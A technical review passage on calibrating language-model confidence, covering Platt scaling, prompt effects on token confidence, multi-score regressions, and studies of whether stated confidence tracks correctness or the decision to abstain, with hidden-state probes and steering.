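Platt scaling changes only the scale of a score, so the improvement it brings shows how much of a model's error came from scale. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* on a benchmark of biology hypotheses, such as the claim that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a certain gene in a certain cell line. The model reads the results of up to 16 related experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. This score is the probability of a given claim, not the model's confidence in its own answer, but the regression has the same form. The label comes from an experiment that the model has not seen. Half of the hypotheses are true, so always stating 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

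The benchmark covers three fields of biology, with 2,000 test cases in each. Igoe and colleagues fitted a slope and an intercept on half of each field's cases, applied them to the other half, and swapped the halves. The table shows the four models that had no training on this task. The calibration error in the table is a version of ECE that needs no bins.

| Model | Brier, raw | Brier, Platt | Calibration error, raw | Calibration error, Platt | AUROC, raw | AUROC, Platt |
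|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, thinking off | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.310 | 0.060 | 0.661 | 0.658 |
| Qwen3, thinking on | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.270 | 0.028 | 0.704 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.260 | 0.024 | 0.737 | 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.239 | 0.031 | 0.752 | 0.751 |

Scaling lowered the four models' Brier scores by 0.077 to 0.102, which moved all of them from worse than a constant 50% forecast to better than it. AUROC changed by at most 0.003, and only because each half of the cases was scaled with its own curve. The models could rank likelier hypotheses above less likely ones, but their stated probabilities were generally too low.

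After Platt scaling, the models differ mostly in how well their scores rank cases. Igoe and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen3 on 96,000 similar cases, and the best had an AUROC of 0.82. Its Brier score after scaling was 0.171, compared with 0.200 for Claude Opus 5. Both models were well calibrated after scaling, so fitting a better curve could hardly have narrowed the gap.

Turning on thinking in Qwen3 improved the raw Brier score by 0.036 but the scaled one by only 0.017, so slightly more than half of the apparent benefit came from better-scaled scores. The rest came from better ranking, and this gain varied by field. After scaling, thinking raised AUROC by 0.078 for the effects of drugs on genes but by only 0.018 for links between genetic variants and traits. Among versions trained on the task, the one that reasoned first had a lower AUROC (0.733) than the one that answered directly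 (0.773).

Platt scaling needs graded cases from the same field. Igoe and colleagues tried an alternative that doesn't, telling the models to start from a prior of 50%. This modestly improved calibration but worsened the ranking.

### The same answer under different prompts

A model's token confidence in an answer such as "Michio Sugeno" depends on the text before it, but a fitted curve takes the score as given. Kim and Kang (2026) measured how much this matters in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets without answer options, for 20 combinations of model and question set with 734 to 1,155 answers each.

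Each model wrote a short answer and a probability in response to one prompt. Kim and Kang kept the answer, the stated probability and the correctness label fixed. They put the answer after different texts and each time computed its token confidence, which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

| Text before the answer | Mean token confidence | AUROC of token confidence |
|---|---|---|
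| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question, with "Answer:" moved to the start of the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| The question with an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The original prompt, which asks for a short guess and its probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 throughout. It ranked answers better than token confidence computed after the bare question, but worse than token confidence computed with the original prompt. Token confidence had a higher AUROC with the original prompt in all 20 combinations. In eight of them, the choice of prompt changed which score ranked answers better, by more than chance could explain.

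The ECE of token confidence barely reflected this, averaging 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 with the original prompt. Yet token confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and above it in all 20 with the original prompt.

Most of the improvement in ranking came from the instruction to give a short guess, not from the request for a probability. When Kim and Kang removed that request from the original prompt, AUROC changed by only 0.002. The short-guess instruction likely helps because a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a two-word answer gets a low probability whether or not it is right. The results for multiple-choice questions fit this explanation. Those prompts all asked for a single letter, and changing the prompt changed AUROC by only 0.043 on average and never changed which score was better. The effect of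 the prompt was at least as big in four larger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters. In base models, which have no instruction training, it was smaller and varied in direction.

Platt scaling did not remove the effect of the prompt. With a separate curve fitted for each prompt, the Brier score was still 0.200 for the bare question and 0.170 for the original prompt. Applying a curve fitted with the original prompt to scores from the bare question raised the Brier score by 0.128, to about 0.33, which is worse than always predicting 50%. Applying the bare-question curve to scores from the original prompt raised the Brier score by 0.049. Anyone who fits a score probe to token confidence therefore has to use the same prompt when computing later scores.

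This may partly explain why earlier studies disagree about whether verbalized or token confidence is better. Kim and Kang reviewed 12 published comparisons containing 15 methods for computing a probability-based score. Nine used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and six used one that did. Four of the 15 descriptions did not fully specify the prompt.

Verbalized confidence also depends on details unrelated to correctness. Kim and Kang placed answers of their own choosing after the prompt and had the model write only the probability. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that accepts several spellings of each answer, the models gave the standard spelling 0.114 more confidence on average than the first listed alternative, although both were correct. Across all four question sets, the reference answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong answer from another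 model. On TriviaQA, the plausible wrong answer received slightly more confidence than the correct answer in its alternative spelling. Answers taken from unrelated questions received low confidence, averaging 0.183. A curve fitted to a model's confidence in its own answers is therefore a poor guide when the model rates answers from another source.

### Building the score and dividing the curve

Even with the prompt fixed, a researcher has to choose how to combine the token probabilities. This choice matters a great deal for code, because most tokens in a corrected program are copied or predictable, and one wrong token can break the program. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares five scores built from the same probabilities. Two are the geometric and arithmetic means over all tokens. The other three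 use only the least probable tokens: the lowest token probability, the average of the lowest few, and a version of that average that gives more weight to tokens that receive more attention from later tokens.

The experiments covered 14 open models on three tasks: 777 bug fixes, 1,041 security fixes and 900 revisions requested by human code reviewers. Each task had between 1,615 and 1,917 separate training examples. On bug fixes, the lowest token probability was the best measure for ranking right answers above wrong ones. It also had the lowest Brier score after Platt scaling for every model.

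ECE distinguished the scores less clearly. CodeLlama-70B's fix exactly matched the reference for 40.5% of the bugs. After scaling, its geometric-mean score had an ECE of 0.03, and its lowest token probability had an ECE of 0.04. But the scaled geometric mean fell into only two of ten confidence bins, and its Brier score of 0.24 was no better than that of a constant prediction. The scaled lowest token probability covered eight bins and had a Brier score of 0.20. With other models, the averaged scores often fell into a single bin because the fitted curve gave nearly every answer the same probability.

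The fitting procedure probably causes part of this collapse. Lin and colleagues fitted the curve to the raw score with a standard penalty on large slopes. The averaged scores of right and wrong answers typically differed by only 0.01 to 0.03, so the curve needs a very steep slope to separate them. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 0.02, a third of 1,917 training answers are right, and the penalty has scikit-learn's default strength. The penalty then shrinks the fitted slope to about a seventh of its unpenalized value. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it reduces the slope by only about 4%.

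Results on the code-review task support this explanation. The averaged scores ranked answers better than the alternatives there, but the arithmetic mean collapsed for nine of the 14 models when the label was an exact match. Standardising the scores before the fit, or removing the penalty, would show how much of the lowest token probability's advantage on that task is real.

Lin and colleagues also questioned whether one curve is enough. Their local Platt scaling groups training examples by confidence score and by the content of the task and answer, then fits a separate slope and intercept to each group. A new answer gets its group's curve. If it fits no group, the method uses either the global curve or the raw score.

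For bug fixes and security fixes, this lowered the ECE of the lowest token probability by at most 0.05. The reductions were much larger for code review. When any progress towards the reference revision counted as correct, ECE fell for 12 of the 14 models, including from 0.20 to 0.08 for Qwen2.5-72B and from 0.24 to 0.08 for DeepSeek-LLM-67B.

These gains may come from a mismatch between the training and test examples, which would be a simpler cause than differences between groups. The training examples for code review came from a larger and noisier collection than the test examples. CodeLlama-70B matched the reference exactly on 51.8% of the test reviews, but the global curve for its geometric-mean score had an ECE of 0.31 and produced almost no probabilities above 0.24. This suggests that accuracy was much lower on the training examples, which would make the fitted intercept too low for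 the test examples. Temperature scaling has no intercept, and it did better than the global Platt curve on this task, with an ECE of 0.09 against 0.21 for CodeLlama-70B's lowest token probability. Local scaling also avoided the low intercept, since for most models the best version on this task used the raw score for answers outside every group.

The comparison also favours the local method because Lin and colleagues tried up to 60 settings for it and seem to have picked the best by their test-set results. They found that 20% to 40% of the test examples would be enough to choose good settings. But a team with that many newly graded reviews (180 to 360) could also refit the intercept of a single curve, which would be the natural baseline.

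In *Adaptive Platt Scaling with Causal Interpretations for Self-Reflective Language Model Uncertainty Estimates*, Sicilia and Alikhani (2025) calibrate a model's uncertainty by comparing its original prediction with its judgement when it reflects on that prediction. They report better calibration on difficult question-answering tasks that require reasoning. Although the title refers to Platt scaling, they describe the algorithm as a form of temperature scaling.

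### Passing questions from one model to another

Calibrated scores are useful when a system has to compare scores from two models. A raw score of 0.9 from one model may correspond to the same accuracy as 0.7 from another, so the difference between raw scores means little. Platt scaling converts each score into an estimated probability that the answer is correct.

Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, used calibrated confidence scores to decide when a Llama model with 8 billion parameters should pass a question to one with 70 billion. They calibrated both models on graded questions and sorted the questions into bins by the small model's confidence. For each bin, they computed how much more confident the large model was on average. The small model answers every new question first. The system keeps that answer if the small model's confidence falls in a bin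 where the large model was only slightly more confident, and otherwise asks the large model.

On five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, routing questions between the two models worked better with calibrated scores than with raw ones. Hao and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gap between the models the system closed, averaged over all possible shares of questions sent to the large model. Random routing scores 0.5 on this measure. With Platt scaling, the system scored 0.701 on MMLU, 0.690 on a set of Python problems and 0.750 on school mathematics. Temperature scaling gave similar scores of 0.701, 0.677 and 0.759, so it matters little that the paper is inconsistent about which method it used for the main language results.

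The routing worked even though calibration was still far from perfect after the correction, which reduced the small model's ECE on MMLU test questions from 0.183 to 0.090. Routing requires only a rough estimate of where the large model's advantage is greatest, but guaranteeing that 90% of accepted answers are right requires accurate probabilities.

### Why a coarse score limits every fit

Language models tend to reuse the same few percentages, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on MMLU. In the biology study, Igoe and colleagues collected 13,056 probabilities from each model, and each model that wrote its probabilities as text used fewer than 100 different values.

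Any function of a score gives the same output for answers with the same score. If a score has only three values, any curve fitted to it gives those answers at most three different outputs. More training data makes those outputs more accurate but cannot separate answers that share an output.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. It states 100% confidence in 900 of its answers, of which 750 are right, and 80% in the other 100, of which 50 are right. The best correction changes 100% to 83% and 80% to 50%. AUROC is 0.594, because most pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied at 100%. Someone who needs 90% accuracy cannot use this score, because even the answers given 100% are right only 83% of the time.

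Now suppose that answer length is also available, as in the table.

| Stated confidence | Length | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Short | 500 | 460 | 92% |
| 100% | Long | 400 | 290 | 72.5% |
| 80% | Long | 100 | 50 | 50% |

A logistic regression on confidence and length can fit all three groups exactly. AUROC rises to 0.716, and the best possible Brier score falls from 0.150 to 0.142. The system can now also accept the 500 short answers at 92% accuracy.

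With two scores, the input to the logistic curve is b + a₁s₁ + a₂s₂. An answer with a lower first score can get the higher probability if its second score compensates, so adding a second score can raise AUROC when rescaling a single score cannot. The second score helps if accuracy varies with it among answers that have the same first score. A second score that is only a transformation of the first, such as its logarithm, adds little or nothing.

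A second feature can be useful even if it doesn't predict correctness by itself. For example, if long and short answers are equally accurate, length alone has an AUROC of 0.5. But total log-probability penalizes long answers, and adding length to the regression can correct for this and improve the ranking.

### Regressions on several scores

Researchers combined scores in this way before chat models became common. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a classifier to decide when a question-answering system should abstain. They used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, rather than a logistic regression. Its features were passage length, answer length and the system's five highest answer probabilities. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions, the system could answer 56% at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% when it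 used only its highest probability.

In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) used a logistic regression with features computed from text alone. They collected several answers to the same question from a model by sampling repeatedly, paraphrasing the question, reordering its sentences, adding mentions of named entities, and removing common words such as "the". For each method, they counted the different meanings among the answers and measured how many words the answers shared. They also split single answers into parts and checked whether the parts contradicted each other. In some cases, the regression's AUROC was more than ten percentage points higher than that of existing methods.

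Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, start with verbalized confidence and three measures of how much the meaning varies across 20 sampled answers. They add features from the 20 most similar questions in a graded reference set. These include whether the model answered each of those questions correctly, how similar each one is to the new question, and the averages and standard deviations of both. The table shows their results for GPT-4.1, with the best of the three sampling measures for each dataset.

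| Dataset | Questions | AUROC, verbalized | AUROC, sampling | AUROC, combined | ECE, verbalized | ECE, verbalized with temperature | ECE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,000 | 0.743 | 0.645 | 0.770 | 0.069 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| Natural Questions | 10,000 | 0.715 | 0.709 | 0.774 | 0.322 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| SciQ | 8,000 | 0.895 | 0.653 | 0.911 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
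| SimpleQA | 4,326 | 0.632 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.325 | 0.183 | 0.040 |

For GPT-4.1, the combination raised AUROC by 0.013 to 0.059 over the best single score. Across GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions, the average gain was 0.032, and the largest was 0.074. In one of the 12 cases, GPT-4.1 mini on SimpleQA, a single sampling measure was slightly better than the combination.

The gain was largest on Natural Questions, where the two kinds of score were about equally good by themselves. On SimpleQA, sampling was already much better than verbalized confidence, and the other features added little. This pattern fits the condition for a useful second feature, although AUROC values alone don't show how much information two scores share.

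Extra features mattered less for calibration. Applying a single temperature to verbalized confidence gave a lower ECE than the combination in five of the 12 cases and the same ECE in one. The combination's clearest advantage was on SimpleQA, where GPT-4.1 still had an ECE of 0.183 after temperature scaling.

Sampling 20 extra answers takes a lot of compute, so Mbacke and colleagues repeated the test with only verbalized confidence and the features from similar questions. The average gain over verbalized confidence alone was 0.015. These features are the same for every answer to a given question, so they can help the regression identify hard questions but not distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

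It is also unclear how much of the gain a logistic regression could achieve, because Mbacke and colleagues trained both a logistic regression and a random forest and reported the better result. A random forest can use interactions that a weighted sum misses.

The baselines in *Pinocchio* test the combination that is easiest to obtain, verbalized confidence and answer length. The test set has 1,953 responses from seven models to questions from 20 text and image benchmarks. No response to a test question was in the training data.

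| Score | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence, raw | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Verbalized confidence, Platt | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| Verbalized confidence, isotonic | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Answer length | 0.566 | 0.237 | 0.028 |
| Verbalized confidence and answer length | 0.649 | 0.229 | 0.021 |
| Fine-tuned model that reads the question and response | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

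Adding length to verbalized confidence raised AUROC by 0.039. Isotonic regression on verbalized confidence alone raised it by 0.034, and the confidence intervals of the two results overlap almost entirely. Isotonic regression can raise AUROC because it merges confidence levels where accuracy falls as confidence rises, which turns wrongly ordered pairs into ties. Much of the apparent gain from adding length may therefore have been achievable by recalibrating the stated percentages alone.

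The last row shows the paper's proposed method, an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to predict whether a response is correct. Its AUROC of 0.863 is far above any result from the two simple scores, so the question and response contain much more evidence about correctness than the stated percentage and the length do. But it was less well calibrated than the Platt-scaled percentages, with an ECE of 0.107 compared with 0.034.

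## Whether stated confidence tracks correctness or willingness to commit

The regressions so far all predicted correctness, but the same method can show what else a score predicts. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested how well models' stated confidence predicts whether an answer is correct and whether the model later stands by it or withholds it. Stated confidence predicted the model's later choice much better than it predicted correctness. Kumaran concludes that it mainly reflects readiness to commit to an answer. The regressions support part of this conclusion, but some of the pattern has simpler explanations.

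### Answer, rate, then commit or abstain

Each step is a separate call to the model. The model first answers a multiple-choice question. Many of the questions come from a four-option version of SimpleQA, which Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) also used in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. In their version, the options for the Rosenblatt award question are Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate.

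In the second call, the model sees the question and its own answer and picks one of ten labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Kumaran converts these to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95. In another call, the model gives a whole number from 0 to 100 instead. In the final call, the model sees the question and answer again and either commits, which sends the answer to a fictitious user, or abstains. The earlier calls don't mention abstention. The final prompt tells the model to be cautious and warns that some questions have no correct option, although every SimpleQA question has one.

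Token confidence is the probability of the chosen option during the first call, with temperature scaling fitted on separate questions. Kumaran tested each of four non-reasoning models (Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, and, with thinking off, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B) on both SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question.

The models withheld between 6% and 83% of their answers. They withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in all eight combinations, though sometimes the difference was small. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong answers and 65% of its right ones, while Gemma 4 withheld 17% and 14%.

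Token confidence predicted correctness better than the labels did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.53 to 0.65. For abstention, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen committed answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen withheld one. The labels' AUROC was higher for abstention than for correctness in every combination, by 0.05 to 0.26 (median 0.13). For token confidence, the median difference was only 0.02. The pattern was similar when Kumaran removed the cautionary wording, although GPT-4o then withheld 35% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72%.

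### Dividing up what the scores explain

The three scores overlap, so Kumaran put them into the same logistic regression and measured what each one added. The measure is McFadden's R², which compares the log-likelihood of the fitted regression with that of a regression that has only an intercept:

R² = 1 − ln L(fitted) / ln L(intercept only)

Here L is the probability that the regression assigns to the observed outcomes. R² is 0 if the scores add nothing and 1 if they predict every outcome with certainty. Useful scores can still produce a low R². In the earlier example with 200 answers, the log-likelihood improves from −134.6 to −130.4, so R² is 0.03.

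Kumaran fitted the regression to each of the seven possible sets of one, two or three scores. A score's unique part is the fall in R² when it is left out of the full regression. The R² that remains after subtracting the three unique parts is shared. For GPT-4o's correctness on SimpleQA, the full regression has an R² of 0.137. Without token confidence this falls to 0.025, so token confidence uniquely accounts for 0.112, or 82% of the total. Leaving out either stated score barely lowers R². The table shows the division for two models on SimpleQA.

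| Model and outcome | Labels, unique | Number, unique | Token confidence, unique | Shared | Total R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, correctness | 0.2% | 0.2% | 81.8% | 17.8% | 0.137 |
| GPT-4o, abstention | 6.7% | 16.4% | 21.3% | 55.6% | 0.438 |
| Gemma 4, correctness | 3.2% | 0.2% | 86.7% | 9.9% | 0.063 |
| Gemma 4, abstention | 59.1% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 37.0% | 0.409 |

Across the eight combinations, token confidence uniquely accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variance in correctness. It uniquely accounted for only 0.5% to 24% of the explained variance in abstention, while the stronger of the two stated scores uniquely accounted for 16% to 64%. GPT-4o on SimpleQA was an exception because token confidence had the largest unique share for both outcomes.

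The totals in the last column are not comparable between outcomes, because McFadden's R² depends on how common each outcome is. The shared part includes anything that the label and the number have in common but token confidence lacks, so it may contain some of the component that Kumaran wants to isolate. Kumaran, however, interprets it as evidence of correctness common to all the scores.

### A threshold could produce the same gap

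Stated confidence can predict abstention better than it predicts correctness, even if it is only an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds exactly the answers it rates below 0.7, its ratings predict abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, however poorly they predict correctness.

Kumaran therefore compares two accounts. In the first, a rating is evidence of correctness plus noise, and the model abstains when the rating is below a threshold. In the second, the rating also contains a component that influences the decision to abstain but is unrelated to correctness. To distinguish the accounts, Kumaran uses token confidence as a stand-in for the evidence of correctness and removes it from the ratings. A linear regression predicts each rating from token confidence, and the residual is the actual rating minus the predicted one. If the regression predicts 0.80 and the model's rating was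 0.95, the residual is +0.15. Kumaran expects the residual to predict neither correctness nor abstention under the first account, and only abstention under the second.

The table shows AUROCs for the labels before and after this step.

| Model and question set | Correctness, raw | Correctness, residual | Abstention, raw | Abstention, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, SimpleQA | 0.560 | 0.502 | 0.786 | 0.731 |
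| Gemma 4, SimpleQA | 0.533 | 0.410 | 0.796 | 0.768 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 0.587 | 0.472 | 0.707 | 0.536 |
| Qwen3, SimpleQA | 0.557 | 0.424 | 0.653 | 0.571 |
| Gemma 3, MMLU-Pro | 0.629 | 0.575 | 0.694 | 0.649 |
| Gemma 4, MMLU-Pro | 0.626 | 0.402 | 0.781 | 0.639 |
| GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | 0.615 | 0.505 | 0.759 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3, MMLU-Pro | 0.645 | 0.525 | 0.691 | 0.633 |

When Kumaran removed token confidence from the labels, the residual still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness only at about chance, with a median of 0.49. When Kumaran instead removed the labels from token confidence, the residual had a median AUROC of 0.69 for correctness and 0.63 for abstention. The two residuals therefore predicted abstention about equally well but differed clearly in how well they predicted correctness.

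This result doesn't rule out the noise account, in which the model applies its threshold to the noisy rating, so noise that lowers a rating also causes abstentions. Suppose the evidence and the noise are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, and the model withholds the lower-rated half of its answers. The noise alone then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.83 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.5, which is the pattern Kumaran attributes to the other account. The residual would fail to predict abstention only if the noise affected the rating but not the decision.

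Kumaran ran these four models without random sampling, so the "noise" can't be chance variation between calls. Something about the question or the answer must push the rating and the decision in the same direction. It could be a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness, such as one that is too high whenever the answer is a familiar name, but the residuals don't show which.

### What the residuals leave in

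Tied ratings are another problem for the correctness column. The residual is the rating minus a multiple of token confidence, so among the many answers with the same rating, it ranks those with the highest token confidence last. Since token confidence predicts correctness, this lowers the residual's AUROC for correctness. Gemma 4's numeric ratings on MMLU-Pro are an extreme case, because 98.6% of them were 100. Token confidence had an AUROC of about 0.79 for correctness there, and the residual had an AUROC of 0.215, close to the roughly 0.21 that reversing the token-confidence ranking would give. Kumaran treats values below 0.5 for the labels as strong evidence against the noise account, but ties could also produce them.

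The nested regressions don't have this problem, because they don't fix in advance how much token confidence to subtract. In these regressions too, the labels added little information about correctness. Their unique share of the explained variance was below 5% in six combinations and 11% to 13% in the other two. These results support the finding that stated confidence adds little to token confidence, but not the claim that it adds nothing.

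The subtraction removes evidence of correctness only to the extent that token confidence measures it. Token confidence explained only 2% to 16% of the variance in the labels, and a linear fit would miss any curved relationship. Some evidence of correctness could remain in the residual and help it predict abstention. Kumaran checked this by also removing the correctness label and, on SimpleQA, a measure of question difficulty. Removing difficulty as well changed the labels' remaining ability to predict abstention by less than two percentage points.

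*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support for treating token confidence as evidence. It tested models on simple two-option tasks, such as choosing the image patch with higher contrast or the city with the larger population. The confidence score was the difference between the two options' logits. Among equally difficult items, answers with higher scores were more often right. As items became easier, the score rose for right answers and usually fell for wrong ones, as a standard model of noisy evidence predicts. On questions about blurred scenes with several objects, the score still predicted correctness but no longer fell for wrong answers as items became easier, so it is unclear what the score represents in complex tasks.

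The same study shows that token confidence can be closely tied to abstention. On the contrast task, the researchers told Qwen2.5 7B to withhold any answer with less than a 60% chance of being right. It withheld 87.7% of its answers, and its decisions to answer or abstain matched a threshold on the logit difference 91.6% of the time. A random rule with the same abstention rate would match about 78% of the time. But 91.2% of the withheld answers were right, so the model was far more cautious than its instructions required. The study did not collect stated confidence, so it can't show whether that would have predicted abstention better than the logit difference did.

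In Kumaran's experiment, the rating and the decision both come from calls in which the model reviews an answer it has already given, whereas token confidence comes from the call that produced the answer. The shared review format may explain some of the link between the rating and the decision. P(True) would be a useful comparison because it also comes from a review but is not a stated rating.

### Ratings that use few values

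*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a different reason why stated confidence tracks correctness poorly. The study compared stated confidence from 0 to 10 with token confidence in 30 open models. On eight classification tasks, the average correlation between the two scores across individual answers was only 0.135. The models again tended to repeat a few high ratings. In a regression across 363 combinations of model, task and prompt, more widely spread ratings were associated with a higher correlation between the two scores but also with larger differences between their values, so a wider spread did not make the ratings accurate probabilities.

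Giving many answers the same rating could also contribute to the gap between abstention and correctness. On SimpleQA, Gemma 4 withheld 15.3% of its answers and got 42.2% wrong. If it had given a low rating to 15.3% of its answers and the same high rating to the rest, its ratings could have reached an AUROC of 1 for abstention but at most 0.68 for correctness, because only about a third of the wrong answers could have received the low rating. The AUROC of Gemma 4's actual labels for correctness was 0.53, well below that limit, so shared ratings can't fully explain the gap.

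Zhang and colleagues also found that placing criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token confidence. Instruction-tuned models had a higher expected calibration error than base models (0.287 against 0.191). These results fit the idea that ratings partly reflect a style of response, but the study has no abstention test, so it doesn't show whether that style is related to willingness to commit.

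Confidence ratings can be useful even when they track correctness only weakly. In a small test with GPT-4.1 nano, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and weighted each vote by its stated confidence. Accuracy was 78.3%, compared with 73.1% for an unweighted vote. The unweighted vote used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, so the difference in prompts may account for some of the gain.

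### Reasoning models

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3 235B with thinking on, Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. The models answered questions from SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and two harder sets, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The labels predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median difference of 0.16. The exception was Kimi K2 on Humanity's Last Exam, where the difference was −0.08 and its confidence interval just reached zero.

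Despite the gap, these models' ratings can still contain information about correctness. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-OSS-120B's labels predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.77 and abstention with an AUROC of 0.96. Kumaran showed the model its reasoning trace when it rated the answer and again when it decided whether to commit, so features of the trace could have influenced both the rating and the decision.

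The residual test is less informative here. Token confidence was available in only seven combinations. Except for free-text answers, it was read from the option probabilities late in the trace or after it. The ratings predicted correctness better than token confidence did in four of the seven, so token confidence is a poor stand-in for the evidence of correctness. After Kumaran removed the effects of token confidence and the correctness label from the ratings, they kept a median of 87% of their ability to predict abstention. The ratings therefore contain something else related to the decision to abstain, but some of it may be evidence of correctness that token confidence missed.

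### Hidden states and steering

Kumaran also fitted probes to Gemma 4's hidden states from just after its answer to a SimpleQA question, before any prompt about abstaining. One probe predicted the model's later decision about whether to abstain, with a cross-validated AUROC of 0.94, and the other predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.66. Results for Gemma 3 were similar, at 0.95 and 0.64. In both models, the two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations.

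The probe for the later decision should have a much higher AUROC than the probe for correctness, regardless of what stated confidence measures. Without random sampling, the question, the options, the answer and the final prompt fully determine the decision, and only the final prompt is new to the model. Correctness depends on a fact that the model may not have learned.

As a control, Kumaran read the activations at the end of the question. The AUROCs there were 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness, and Kumaran concludes that the decision signal appears largely after the model has committed to an answer. But the control position also comes before the list of options, so the rise from 0.68 to 0.94 could come partly from reading the options. A probe between the options and the answer would separate the effect of reading the options from the effect of committing to an answer.

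Probes show only that information is present. To test whether that information affects the decision, Kumaran used steering, adding a chosen vector to the model's activations while it runs. The vector was the average difference in activations between answers with high and low ratings, minus the part that overlapped with an equivalent vector for token confidence. Kumaran added it at the end of the commit-or-abstain prompt on 200 held-out questions. Steering towards low ratings made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high ratings had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering.

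A direction associated with ratings can therefore change the decision. The vector specific to token confidence also changed it, so this influence is not unique to stated confidence. Kumaran ran this test only in Gemma 4 because the two vectors were too similar to separate in Gemma 3 (cosine similarity of about 0.80).

Kumaran and colleagues had already steered Gemma 3 in their causal study, where abstaining was a fifth answer option. They derived their steering vector from token probabilities, not ratings. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest steering towards high confidence. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how confidence maps to abstention.

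That split doesn't separate confidence from willingness to answer. The researchers built the vector by contrasting answers that were much more probable than the abstention option with answers that were only slightly more probable. They measured the shift in confidence partly by the probability of abstaining, which largely determines whether the model abstains. Accuracy on the answered questions also changed much less than the number answered, falling from 59.2% to 53.7% as the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%.

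The causal study's findings on what stated confidence adds match those of Kumaran's later study. In GPT-4o, Gemma 3, DeepSeek and Qwen 80B, adding either ratings or token confidence to a regression that already included the other improved its prediction of abstention, although the ratings predicted correctness less well than token confidence did.

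## Probes of hidden states in non-reasoning models

Kumaran's probe for correctness in Gemma 4 had an AUROC of 0.66. Other researchers have reported AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.97 for similar probes. The results vary partly because the researchers used different tasks and partly because they fit the probes differently.

### Fitting a logistic regression to thousands of activations

A hidden-state probe gives each activation its own weight:

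p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d·z_d)))

Here b is the intercept, d is the number of entries in the vector, and z₁ to z_d are those entries after standardisation. The weights define one direction in activation space, and p depends only on how far the vector lies along it.

To collect the vectors, researchers run the model on a question, with or without its answer, and save the hidden state at one token and one layer. They usually use the last token because each hidden state can depend only on its own token and earlier ones, so only the last can reflect the whole text.

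Probes often work best on a layer near the middle of the model. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, fitted probes at every eighth layer of five open models. On factual questions, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.79 at layer 16 and 0.66 at layer 32, the last. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, tested 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. The best layer was 46% to 75% of the way through models with at least a billion parameters, but was the last layer in the older and smaller GPT-2 models. For Gemma-2-2B, the best layer was 15 of 26. Alves and Vermeersch probed only the final layer of that model's instruction-tuned version, so they may not have found its best probe.

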